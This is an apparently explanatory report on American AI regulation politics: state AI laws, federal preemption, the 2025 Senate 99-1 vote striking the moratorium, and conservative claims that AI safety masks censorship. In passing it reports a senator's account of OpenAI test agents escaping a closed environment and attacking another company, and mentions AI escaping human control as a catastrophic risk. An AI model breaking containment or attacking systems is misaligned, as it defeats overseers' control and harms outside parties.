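# The American populist right, AI regulation and the 2025 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws

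## State AI laws, federal preemption and the two camps on the American right

States write most of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years through a provision in President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Some of the loudest opponents were Trump's allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. They distrust the large technology companies and want government to restrain them. Many people on the right also distrust "AI safety", the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because they see it as a cover for censorship. A Republican who welcomed the vote may therefore still oppose a law that requires AI companies to test their most powerful systems for danger.

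### Why the states write the law

Congress has passed very little on AI. The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which in practice requires support from both parties, and the parties disagree about what a federal AI law should contain and whether it should override state laws. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators tried to agree on an AI safety bill, but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

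State legislatures can act on AI more easily than Congress can. In most states one party holds the governorship and both chambers (a trifecta), and AI keeps coming up in areas that state law already covered, such as insurance, professional licensing and consumer fraud. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, describe most of the 2025 effort as practical problem-solving, such as deciding how state agencies should use AI or how to safeguard children. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 more in the first half of 2026. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa put the 2025 figure at roughly 100, presumably because they define an AI law more narrowly.

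Laws to protect children have the widest appeal. In 2026 Connecticut passed one on companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing relationship with a user. According to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), the law bars these chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless their makers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and have given parents tools to manage their child's use. Fourteen states passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. By Brennen's count, Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in eight of them.

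Colorado passed the best-known law on AI discrimination in 2024. It aimed to stop AI systems from treating people unfairly in decisions about jobs, loans or medical care. The state's Democratic governor thought it was too burdensome, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about them. Brennen sees a "near total collapse" of such broad laws across the country.

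The state laws most relevant to the argument over catastrophic risk cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Lawmakers often define these developers by a training threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies reach. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, requiring developers to adopt a safety framework, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to a regulator. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that adds a yearly outside audit, almost unanimously and with Republican support. But Democrats run all three states. In Republican Utah, a similar bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

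### Ceilings, floors and the moratorium

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption from a federal law's structure and purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2019).

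The Trump administration has tried the second route on AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. An executive order of December 2025 had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's moves through the end of November 2026, none of which is a statute.

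If Congress does write a statute, its effect on state AI laws will depend largely on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal standard. Under a floor, the federal standard is a minimum and stricter state laws survive. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may require cleaner water than the federal standard but may not allow dirtier water. If a federal AI law gave developers fifteen days to report a dangerous malfunction, a floor would let California require a report within three days. A ceiling would not, and developers would have one deadline for the whole country. The first text of the House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, its Democratic co-author proposed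 turning that clause into a floor.

The 2025 moratorium would have kept states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (five in a failed compromise) without setting a federal standard, so it fits neither category. Unless Congress wrote a standard in that time, much of what the state laws covered would have had no AI-specific rules.

### Catastrophe and content

Catastrophic risk is the danger of mass harm from advanced AI. The usual examples are help in making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, and an AI system that escapes human control. Other harms come from what a system says or shows, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to kill herself, a faked nude photograph, or a cloned singing voice. Misinformation and political bias are also harms of this kind, and they are the most contentious because people disagree about what counts as either.

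Politicians tend to discuss catastrophic risks from AI alongside harms involving content. One example is *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026), an article by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It begins with a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could escape human control and an account of OpenAI test agents that broke out of a closed environment and attacked another company. A few paragraphs later, it turns to child sexual abuse material, copyright and the imitation of Tennessee's musicians.

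The remedies are different, though. A law against harmful content has to require some content moderation, in which platforms or AI developers decide what people may say, show or generate. A law against catastrophe can mostly leave output alone and regulate the company's conduct by requiring it to publish a safety plan, allow audits, report accidents and protect employees who speak up. Decoupling is the attempt to write catastrophic-risk policy of this second kind, with no rules about what people or models may say.

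The separation is not quite complete, because a regulator that tests whether a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is testing the model's output. Few conservatives object to that, however. Their complaint is about opinions, which a statute on audits and incident reports can avoid entirely.

### The populist right and the tech right

Conservatives on the populist right distrust large technology companies and accept the use of government power against them. Bannon is their best-known voice on AI. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 other Trump allies in a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Hawley has made hostility to big technology firms a theme of his Senate career and has written AI bills with Democrats. Marjorie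 Taylor Greene, who represented Georgia in the House in 2025, attacked the moratorium as a violation of states' rights. Blackburn, whose main causes are children's online safety and performers' rights, won the governorship of Tennessee in November 2026 and must leave the Senate to take office, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026).

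The tech right consists of investors, officials and legislators who want light AI regulation and one national rule. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, leads the effort in Congress to override state AI laws, and he has proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until the spring of 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science advisory council. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that companies should make their own products safe. He also said China would race ahead if American developers paused (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

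This camp's main complaint is the "patchwork" of fifty states with fifty sets of rules. Sacks has cited some 1,200 state bills as evidence. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank on marriage and family life, disputes this picture in a policy memo because only 136 of 1,136 bills in an earlier count became law. The number of bills enacted is the better measure of what a company has to obey, though a few demanding laws in large states could burden companies more than a hundred trivial ones.

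The labels are rough. Blackburn fights the technology companies but wants "one rulebook for AI". Cruz took part in the 2026 Senate negotiations over a bill that, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would override state laws and give the federal government power to stop a model's release. That power is close to the one proposed in Bannon's letter. In Florida, Republicans have disagreed among themselves. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "Bill of Rights" with parental controls on chatbots, but the Republican speaker of the state House held it back because, he said, Trump wanted Washington in charge.

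### The question

If catastrophic-risk policy contained no speech rules, would the right support it, and would that support last?

Clean drafting may not be enough. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the administration justified preemption by the danger of "woke" state laws, and gives as examples both Colorado's discrimination act and New York's law on frontier developers, although the New York law is about catastrophe. On a podcast released four days after the November 2026 midterms and covered in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models, and that its officials would use their power over releases to demand action on "disinformation and misinformation". He objects to the power itself, whatever the statute says about speech. Readers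 who accept this objection will want to know who would approve models and what a court could do about abuse, while those who find it far-fetched will expect decoupling to win over a fair number of Republicans.

Lasting support also matters for getting bills through Congress. Democrats won both chambers in those midterms, with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto by Trump. Those Republicans would have to hold their position while a Democratic Congress pushed the policy and, quite possibly, their own president fought it.

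### Four things people mean by support

"Support for AI regulation" covers at least four positions, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Some people want to defend the powers of the states. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a House draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Others who care about state powers may want no new AI rules from anyone. A federal law on catastrophic risk could lose their votes if it barred states from passing stricter laws.

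Judging by the laws they pass, Republican legislators favor protecting children more than any other position, and it is the one that fits decoupling worst. Companion-chatbot laws directly regulate what a machine may say to a minor about sex or self-harm. Eight Republican-run states passed such laws in half a year, so conservatives who dislike speech rules plainly make an exception for children. Support for these laws is therefore weak evidence of their views on other issues.

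Testing frontier models is the position that addresses catastrophic risk. A company could be required to publish its own safety plan, submit to an outside audit, or, most strictly, get a government license before release. The letter Bannon joined asked for licensing. A Republican could well accept audits but oppose licenses, and Sacks's warning about censorship is a much stronger argument against licenses than against audits.

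Testing AI makes sense if a safe version is possible and an examiner could recognize it. People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, doubt one or the other, at least for now. The most visible advocates of a ban in Congress are on the left. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes a call for a ban from Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to imprison for 20 years anyone who builds such a system. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), nonetheless sees some support in both parties. Since the autumn of 2026, Trump has used "Super Intelligence" as his name for AI in general, so a Republican who praises it may only be thinking of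 chatbots.

Polls and votes don't show which of these positions people hold. Straight Arrow News cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but a worried parent, a states' rights conservative and someone who fears extinction could all have given that answer. Similarly, a senator could have joined the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium to save a Tennessee law against cloning singers' voices, without having an opinion on whether anyone should test frontier models.

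## How the ten-year ban on state AI laws was written and voted down

The proposed ban on state AI laws lasted about seven weeks, from May 11, 2025, when a House committee chairman released it, to the early morning of July 1, when the Senate voted it down. Republicans rewrote it several times, first to satisfy Senate rules and then to win over one Republican senator, and each rewrite gave somebody a new reason to oppose it.

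### The House clause

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the first version of the ban into his committee's share of Trump's budget bill. The committee's *Committee Print* (2025) gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. A subsection of the same section, headed "Moratorium", bars states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems".

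The last of those terms, automated decision system, covered far more than chatbots. The drafters defined it as any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the same breadth in the Senate's later version. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she warned that states might lose oversight of insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and the models used to set utility rates.

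The exceptions were narrow. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and purchasing for it. The text also referred to "generally applicable" laws, such as a fraud statute that treats a scam the same way whether a person or a program runs it. But the version the House passed was poorly drafted and joined these conditions with "and", as shown in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Read literally, it spared a law only if the law both helped AI along and placed no special requirement on it, and a fraud statute does not help AI along. A state could have replied that a fraud statute does not regulate AI in the first place, and judges might well have agreed, but only after a lawsuit.

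The clause would have had a clearer effect on catastrophic-risk laws. It barred states from placing several kinds of requirement on AI, including rules on design, performance and documentation. The frontier laws that California and New York adopted later that year consist largely of documentation rules, so neither state could have enforced its law under the House text unless the law qualified for an exception. The House Rules Committee had added a late exception for any law that "carries a criminal penalty", as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. In principle, a state could have saved its safety law by threatening executives with prosecution, though the sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that.

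All 29 Republicans on Guthrie's committee voted for the ban and all 24 Democrats against it, according to Radical Compliance's *GOP Moves Ban on State AI Laws*. The full House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. The bill was 1,038 pages long, according to the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the ban. The moratorium began on page 278.

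Marjorie Taylor Greene cast one of the 215 votes for the bill. In June she announced that she had not known about the clause, called it "a violation of state rights" and wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* describes this as the first significant vocal opposition from a Republican member. But Blackburn had criticized the clause at a Senate hearing the day before the House vote, because it would override Tennessee's law against cloning singers' voices, so the dispute was already public. It is still easy to believe that Greene had missed the clause, given the length of the bill. The bill passed by one vote, so a no from her would have defeated it, though the leadership would presumably have cut the clause to win her back.

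### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, the procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that do not affect the budget out of such bills. It also keeps out provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to another policy goal, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explains. Any senator can object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Overriding the ruling takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

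A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* suggests that House Republicans may have hoped to solve this by placing the ban beside the $500 million for federal computers. The link was weak because the Commerce Department would have received the money whatever the states did.

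Cruz tied the moratorium to federal spending. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that his committee's June 5 text replaced the outright ban with an offer to states of a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI regulation. The money would pass through the BEAD broadband program. Congress has often bought state cooperation this way. In 1984, for example, it withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Because a condition on a grant is a spending provision, the new text had a much better chance under the Byrd rule.

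Cruz and Cantwell never agreed on how much money was at stake. The federal government had already allotted all $42.45 billion of BEAD's money to the states, though the companies that would build the networks were still waiting for theirs. The June 5 text would have let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Cantwell argued that a later draft still reached the whole program, including states that never asked for new money. On her reading, Utah, for example, would have had to stop enforcing its law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, or see its $317 million frozen. Cruz's office answered that the condition was voluntary, and that a state could lose its earlier grant only if it also took some of the new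 money.

The strength of the ban depended on whose account was right. Spread evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, and few legislatures would give up their AI laws for ten years for that amount, though many would for $317 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) describes a possibility between the two accounts, in which a state that accepted any new money and then broke the moratorium could also lose its old grant. If so, a cautious governor could have refused the new money and kept both the old grant and the state's laws, unless the commerce secretary found a way to make the state accept, as Cantwell feared he would.

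The parliamentarian accepted the new form. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the approved text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", although it still ran for ten years. After Cruz revised the wording again, the parliamentarian confirmed on June 27 that it satisfied the Byrd rule.

Until then, Democrats could hope to remove the clause on procedural grounds, without Republican help. Now they needed Republican votes, and the rewrite made those easier to get because Republicans who might not have cared about a dispute over AI law had to consider the internet grants their states were counting on. Texas governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, which would probably have put the state's share of the new money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*. John Cornyn, the other Texas senator, was "concerned" about what would happen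 to that law.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

Much of the organized opposition came from people who make or enforce state law, and many of them were Republicans. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led a letter against the ban from 17 Republican governors to the leaders of the House and Senate. That was a majority of the party's governors, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The attorneys general of 40 states, from both parties, also opposed the ban, as did 520 state legislators in a letter of June 3. The Transparency Coalition counted 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent among the legislators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release about Cantwell's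 campaign, lists opponents ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress.

Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, wrote an open letter of her own. The Texas legislature meets regularly only every other year and had just ended its session after passing laws to protect children from AI. "This moratorium [would] undo that", she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, and lawmakers would have had to wait two years to respond. She also said she wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly.

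| Opponent | Document or occasion | Stated grounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general, both parties | Joint opposition; two of them joined Cantwell and Blackburn at a June 18 roundtable | Consumer protection (the subject of the roundtable) | Senate Commerce Committee |
| 17 Republican governors | Letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader John Thune | States' power to protect their citizens | Woolf |
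| 520 legislators from all 50 states | Letter of June 3 | States' freedom to govern AI | Transparency Coalition |
| Angela Paxton | Open letter and interviews | "Federal overreach"; children; AI-generated child sexual abuse images | The Texas Tribune; Woolf |
| Parents of children who died after online harms | Letter of late June | Children; companies' accountability | Brown and O'Brien |
| Marsha Blackburn | Senate hearing and floor speech | Children; performers' voices and likenesses | Hendrix and Lima-Strong; Brown and O'Brien |
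| Maria Cantwell | Memo and press releases | Broadband money; consumers; robocalls; deepfakes | Cantwell; Senate Commerce Committee |

None of these objections was about catastrophic risk. The governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but said they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Groups that want stronger AI safeguards mostly made the same arguments as the ban's other opponents. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied senators against the ban, talked to The Texas Tribune about states' rights, jobs and online safety.

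The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, was the clearest exception. It was preparing advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax that would remind conservatives of earlier warnings, some from Cruz himself, about superhuman AI "going rogue". But when its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Tribune why he opposed the moratorium, he cited the states' "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens and their value as places to test laws.

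Some of these Republicans may still have feared an AI catastrophe, but the leading opponents did not give that as a reason. A governor trying to persuade a Republican majority leader would choose the argument most likely to work on him, which was states' rights.

### The deal between Blackburn and Cruz

Blackburn had spent weeks asking Cruz to exempt the laws she cared about. On Friday, June 27, her office announced that she would offer an amendment to remove the ban altogether, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). By Sunday she had reached an agreement with Cruz and dropped that plan.

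The agreement cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the tie to broadband money. It also let several kinds of state law stay in force, including judge-made common law and laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Voice was included to protect the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's voice-cloning law. But these laws were exempt only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to the text reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*.

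Critics objected to the limit because a law written to stop AI from doing something burdens AI on purpose. In a joint letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, more than 130 organizations argued that many child-safety laws respond to problems that algorithms created, so they burden AI systems "by design" and would fall outside the exemption.

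The sentence was also ambiguous because the limit follows common law, the last item on the list, and could be read as applying only to that item. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats circulated an analysis arguing that it must apply to the whole list. According to the analysis, common law is general and would rarely single out AI, so a limit on common law alone would have had little effect. The ELVIS Act, by contrast, "absolutely could (and likely does)" place a disproportionate burden on AI. LawAI, a legal research group, likewise concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws its drafters had in mind.

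The words "generally applicable", which introduced the list, caused another problem. Cantwell pointed out in her release that many states regulate telemarketers who use automatic dialers more strictly than those who dial by hand. Such a law treats machines differently, so it is not generally applicable, and the pause might have suspended robocall rules that Arkansas has had since 1981. Chatbot laws had the same weakness, and her examples included a New York proposal to make chatbots offer a suicide hotline when users mention self-harm and a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots for recreational use. The companion-chatbot laws that Republican states passed in 2026 would have faced the same objection.

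She also warned that the deal could disrupt lawsuits already in court. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features that they said addicted teenagers. Social media feeds run on automated decision systems, so a company could have argued that the state law behind such a suit placed an undue burden on its algorithm. Cantwell predicted that Meta and TikTok would get a "get out of jail free card", which assumes that courts would have accepted the argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, more cautiously predicted a flood of litigation that might leave the country with a different patchwork of rules, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

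The R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where Adam Thierer had proposed a moratorium the year before, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. R Street argued that the ban had always spared general laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product recalls, and that the compromise "simply adds a few specific mentions" of such laws. This answers the fear that states would lose all their consumer protections. But if the new words only gave examples of laws that were already safe, Blackburn had won little for a law aimed at voice-cloning software.

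Nobody in these negotiations proposed an exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. If the deal had held, a state could have tried to defend its child-safety law in court under the new list of exemptions, but no exemption would have covered a law requiring safety plans from frontier developers.

The agreement lasted less than a day. Parents' groups, unions and children's advocates attacked it on Monday, and Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf. Blackburn withdrew from it that evening. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell had already filed an amendment with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to delete the whole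 provision. Blackburn now signed on to it, as did Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.

### The vote

The Senate reached the AI clause after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during a "vote-a-rama", the marathon of amendment votes that comes before the passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, Axios reported, which is why there is a recorded count of 99 to 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists it as record vote 363, on an amendment "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence".

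On the Senate floor, Blackburn said it was frustrating that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes when the states had done so.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban. He told The Dispatch that China does not regulate AI province by province and that separate state laws would put "a little bit of water in our gas tank". He opposed Trump's budget bill as a whole, so party loyalty does not explain his vote.

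Cruz blamed "outside interests". He said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before, and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He then named those who had "hated the moratorium": China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader, transgender groups, and radical left organizations that he said hoped Democratic states would "mandate woke AI".

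Cruz's account is partly right. Groups and politicians on the left did want to protect state rules against algorithmic discrimination, and Cantwell's release listed Colorado's discrimination law among those the deal would suspend. But as Brown and O'Brien observed, Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators. A Republican senator had more reason to listen to them than to Newsom.

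Worry about bias against conservatives led Cruz to defend the ban and Blackburn to oppose it. Cruz feared that Democratic states would make AI politically biased. When Blackburn included conservatives among the victims of Big Tech, she was presumably thinking of the complaint that technology companies suppress conservative opinion.

The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed to the Senate's version on July 3 and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz said the ban would "absolutely" return.

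### How many Republicans opposed the ban

Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that the vote showed "just how unpopular" the moratorium was "among voters and state leaders of both parties". She may be right about voters and state leaders, but the 99 to 1 count is a badly misleading measure of opposition among senators, because Cruz himself voted with the 99.

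The ban had strong support until the last night. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, and it was the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). After Cruz withdrew the compromise, senators who supported the ban could only vote to delete the clause or defend the ten-year version, which its sponsor had given up. Voting to keep it would have achieved nothing and would have given their opponents material for a campaign ad about children and chatbots. Cruz acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark from The Hill quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

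Republicans also risked little by opposing the ban. Blackburn's office said she wanted Trump's bill signed as soon as possible, and Sanders called the vote a win for both the bill and the governors. The bill passed the Senate by one vote, so the party's leaders had good reason to drop anything that might lose them a senator.

Statements from before the vote are a better guide to what Republican senators thought than the vote itself. The Texas Tribune named four as the most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Andrews also counted four who had spoken out from the beginning. Collins makes five, if her late sponsorship of the amendment reflected a settled view. Cornyn could be a sixth, but he was mainly worried about the Texas law and doubted that Congress could write AI rules that would keep up with the technology. By this count, four to six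 of the 53 Republican senators, or about a tenth, opposed the moratorium before the vote, while 52 voted to strike it.

The real number was probably somewhat higher. Some senators who never spoke up came from states whose governors had signed the letter, and they could wait and see. But the public record does not support a figure near 52, or even a majority of the Republican caucus.

Four Republicans were enough. A tie defeats an amendment, so Blackburn and Cantwell needed 51 votes, and the 47 Democrats plus four Republicans made exactly that. This is also why Cruz worked so hard on Blackburn. If she had stuck to the deal, the amendment would have had 50 votes and failed, unless Collins or another Republican had joined its supporters. Cruz's "passed easily" therefore looks optimistic. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who lobbied on the issue, told Woolf that at about one in the morning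 everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the ban, thought the ban might have survived a vote only hours earlier.

Blackburn, who had the most influence on the outcome, did not object to preemption itself, but she wanted Congress to pass national laws on children's safety and privacy before it overrode the states. At the May hearing she said that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", and she repeated that condition in her statement on leaving the deal.

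## The view that AI safety is a cover for censorship

When Cruz complained on the night of the vote that Democratic states hoped to "mandate woke AI", he drew on an argument that investors and Republican politicians had been making for two years. They say that officials and activists who policed opinion on social media in the name of fighting "misinformation" now want to do the same to AI in the name of "safety".

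### The argument in its holders' words

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, made an early and influential version of this argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Fortune (2023) quoted his warning that "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" wanted to impose its views on AI, which he expected to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If people learn, work and deal with their government through AI, whoever writes its rules will have more power than any social media moderator has had.

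Andreessen (2023) accepted that free speech has limits and that every country bans some content, such as child pornography. But he argued that once a system exists to block the worst material, government agencies and pressure groups demand that it block more and more. He thought this had already happened on social media.

By late 2024 Andreessen was putting it more bluntly. AI companies "were born as censorship machines", he said in an interview quoted by UnHerd, and political control of AI would be a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, or perhaps a million times. MRC Free Speech America (2024), part of a conservative media watchdog, reported his claim that AI companies had brought in many social media censors to continue the same work. His example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn a Black George Washington earlier that year. Google said it had tuned the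 system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. Andreessen called the pictures "100% intentional". Either way, Google had changed how its product depicted history through settings that users could not see.

In October 2025 Cruz held a hearing on "jawboning", his term for officials bullying private companies into silencing people. In his opening statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he said that officials had suppressed posts about vaccine mandates and mail-in voting "under the guise of 'safety' or 'national security'". He said the Biden administration had then tried to bring this "censorship playbook" to AI by having developers submit their products for testing and by funding "propaganda tools".

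The harshest version comes from conservative commentators who aim it at the safety movement itself. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* contends that "'safety' is doing the same work here that 'misinformation' did during the covid era". Its main target is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and which trains its models on a written "constitution" that no voter approved. The article describes people who want to stop AI development altogether as useful to the censors, because "let us control what AI can say" sounds moderate next to a total ban. It imagines that under a Democratic president such as Gavin Newsom, companies would work with the government to widen their definition of harmful content through thousands of small changes to training data that the public would never see.

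The argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on everyone in AI safety lying. The Dossier concedes that some people in the field sincerely want protection against runaway superintelligence, but says many others only want to impose their own worldview on users.

### From an essay to federal policy

The Republican Party adopted the argument in its July 2024 platform. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

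In Congress, the House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, gathered evidence for this view. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, by the Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman, describes two reports by a subcommittee on which she served. The first, in February 2024, accused the National Science Foundation of paying universities and nonprofits millions of dollars to develop AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale". The second, a December 2024 staff report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*, dealt with control of AI itself. It recommended that Congress keep the government out of private decisions about "misinformation" and "bias" in AI, stop paying for censorship research, and avoid regulation that gave officials leverage over developers. The last recommendation could rule out a safety law that never mentions speech.

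Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", the theme of the first such summit in 2023. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" and criticized the European Union's Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". He also said that preventing a predator from preying on a child online was quite different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. Republican legislators made the same distinction when they passed their chatbot laws for children. But distinguishing child protection from censorship does not settle what to do about a model that can help make a bioweapon.

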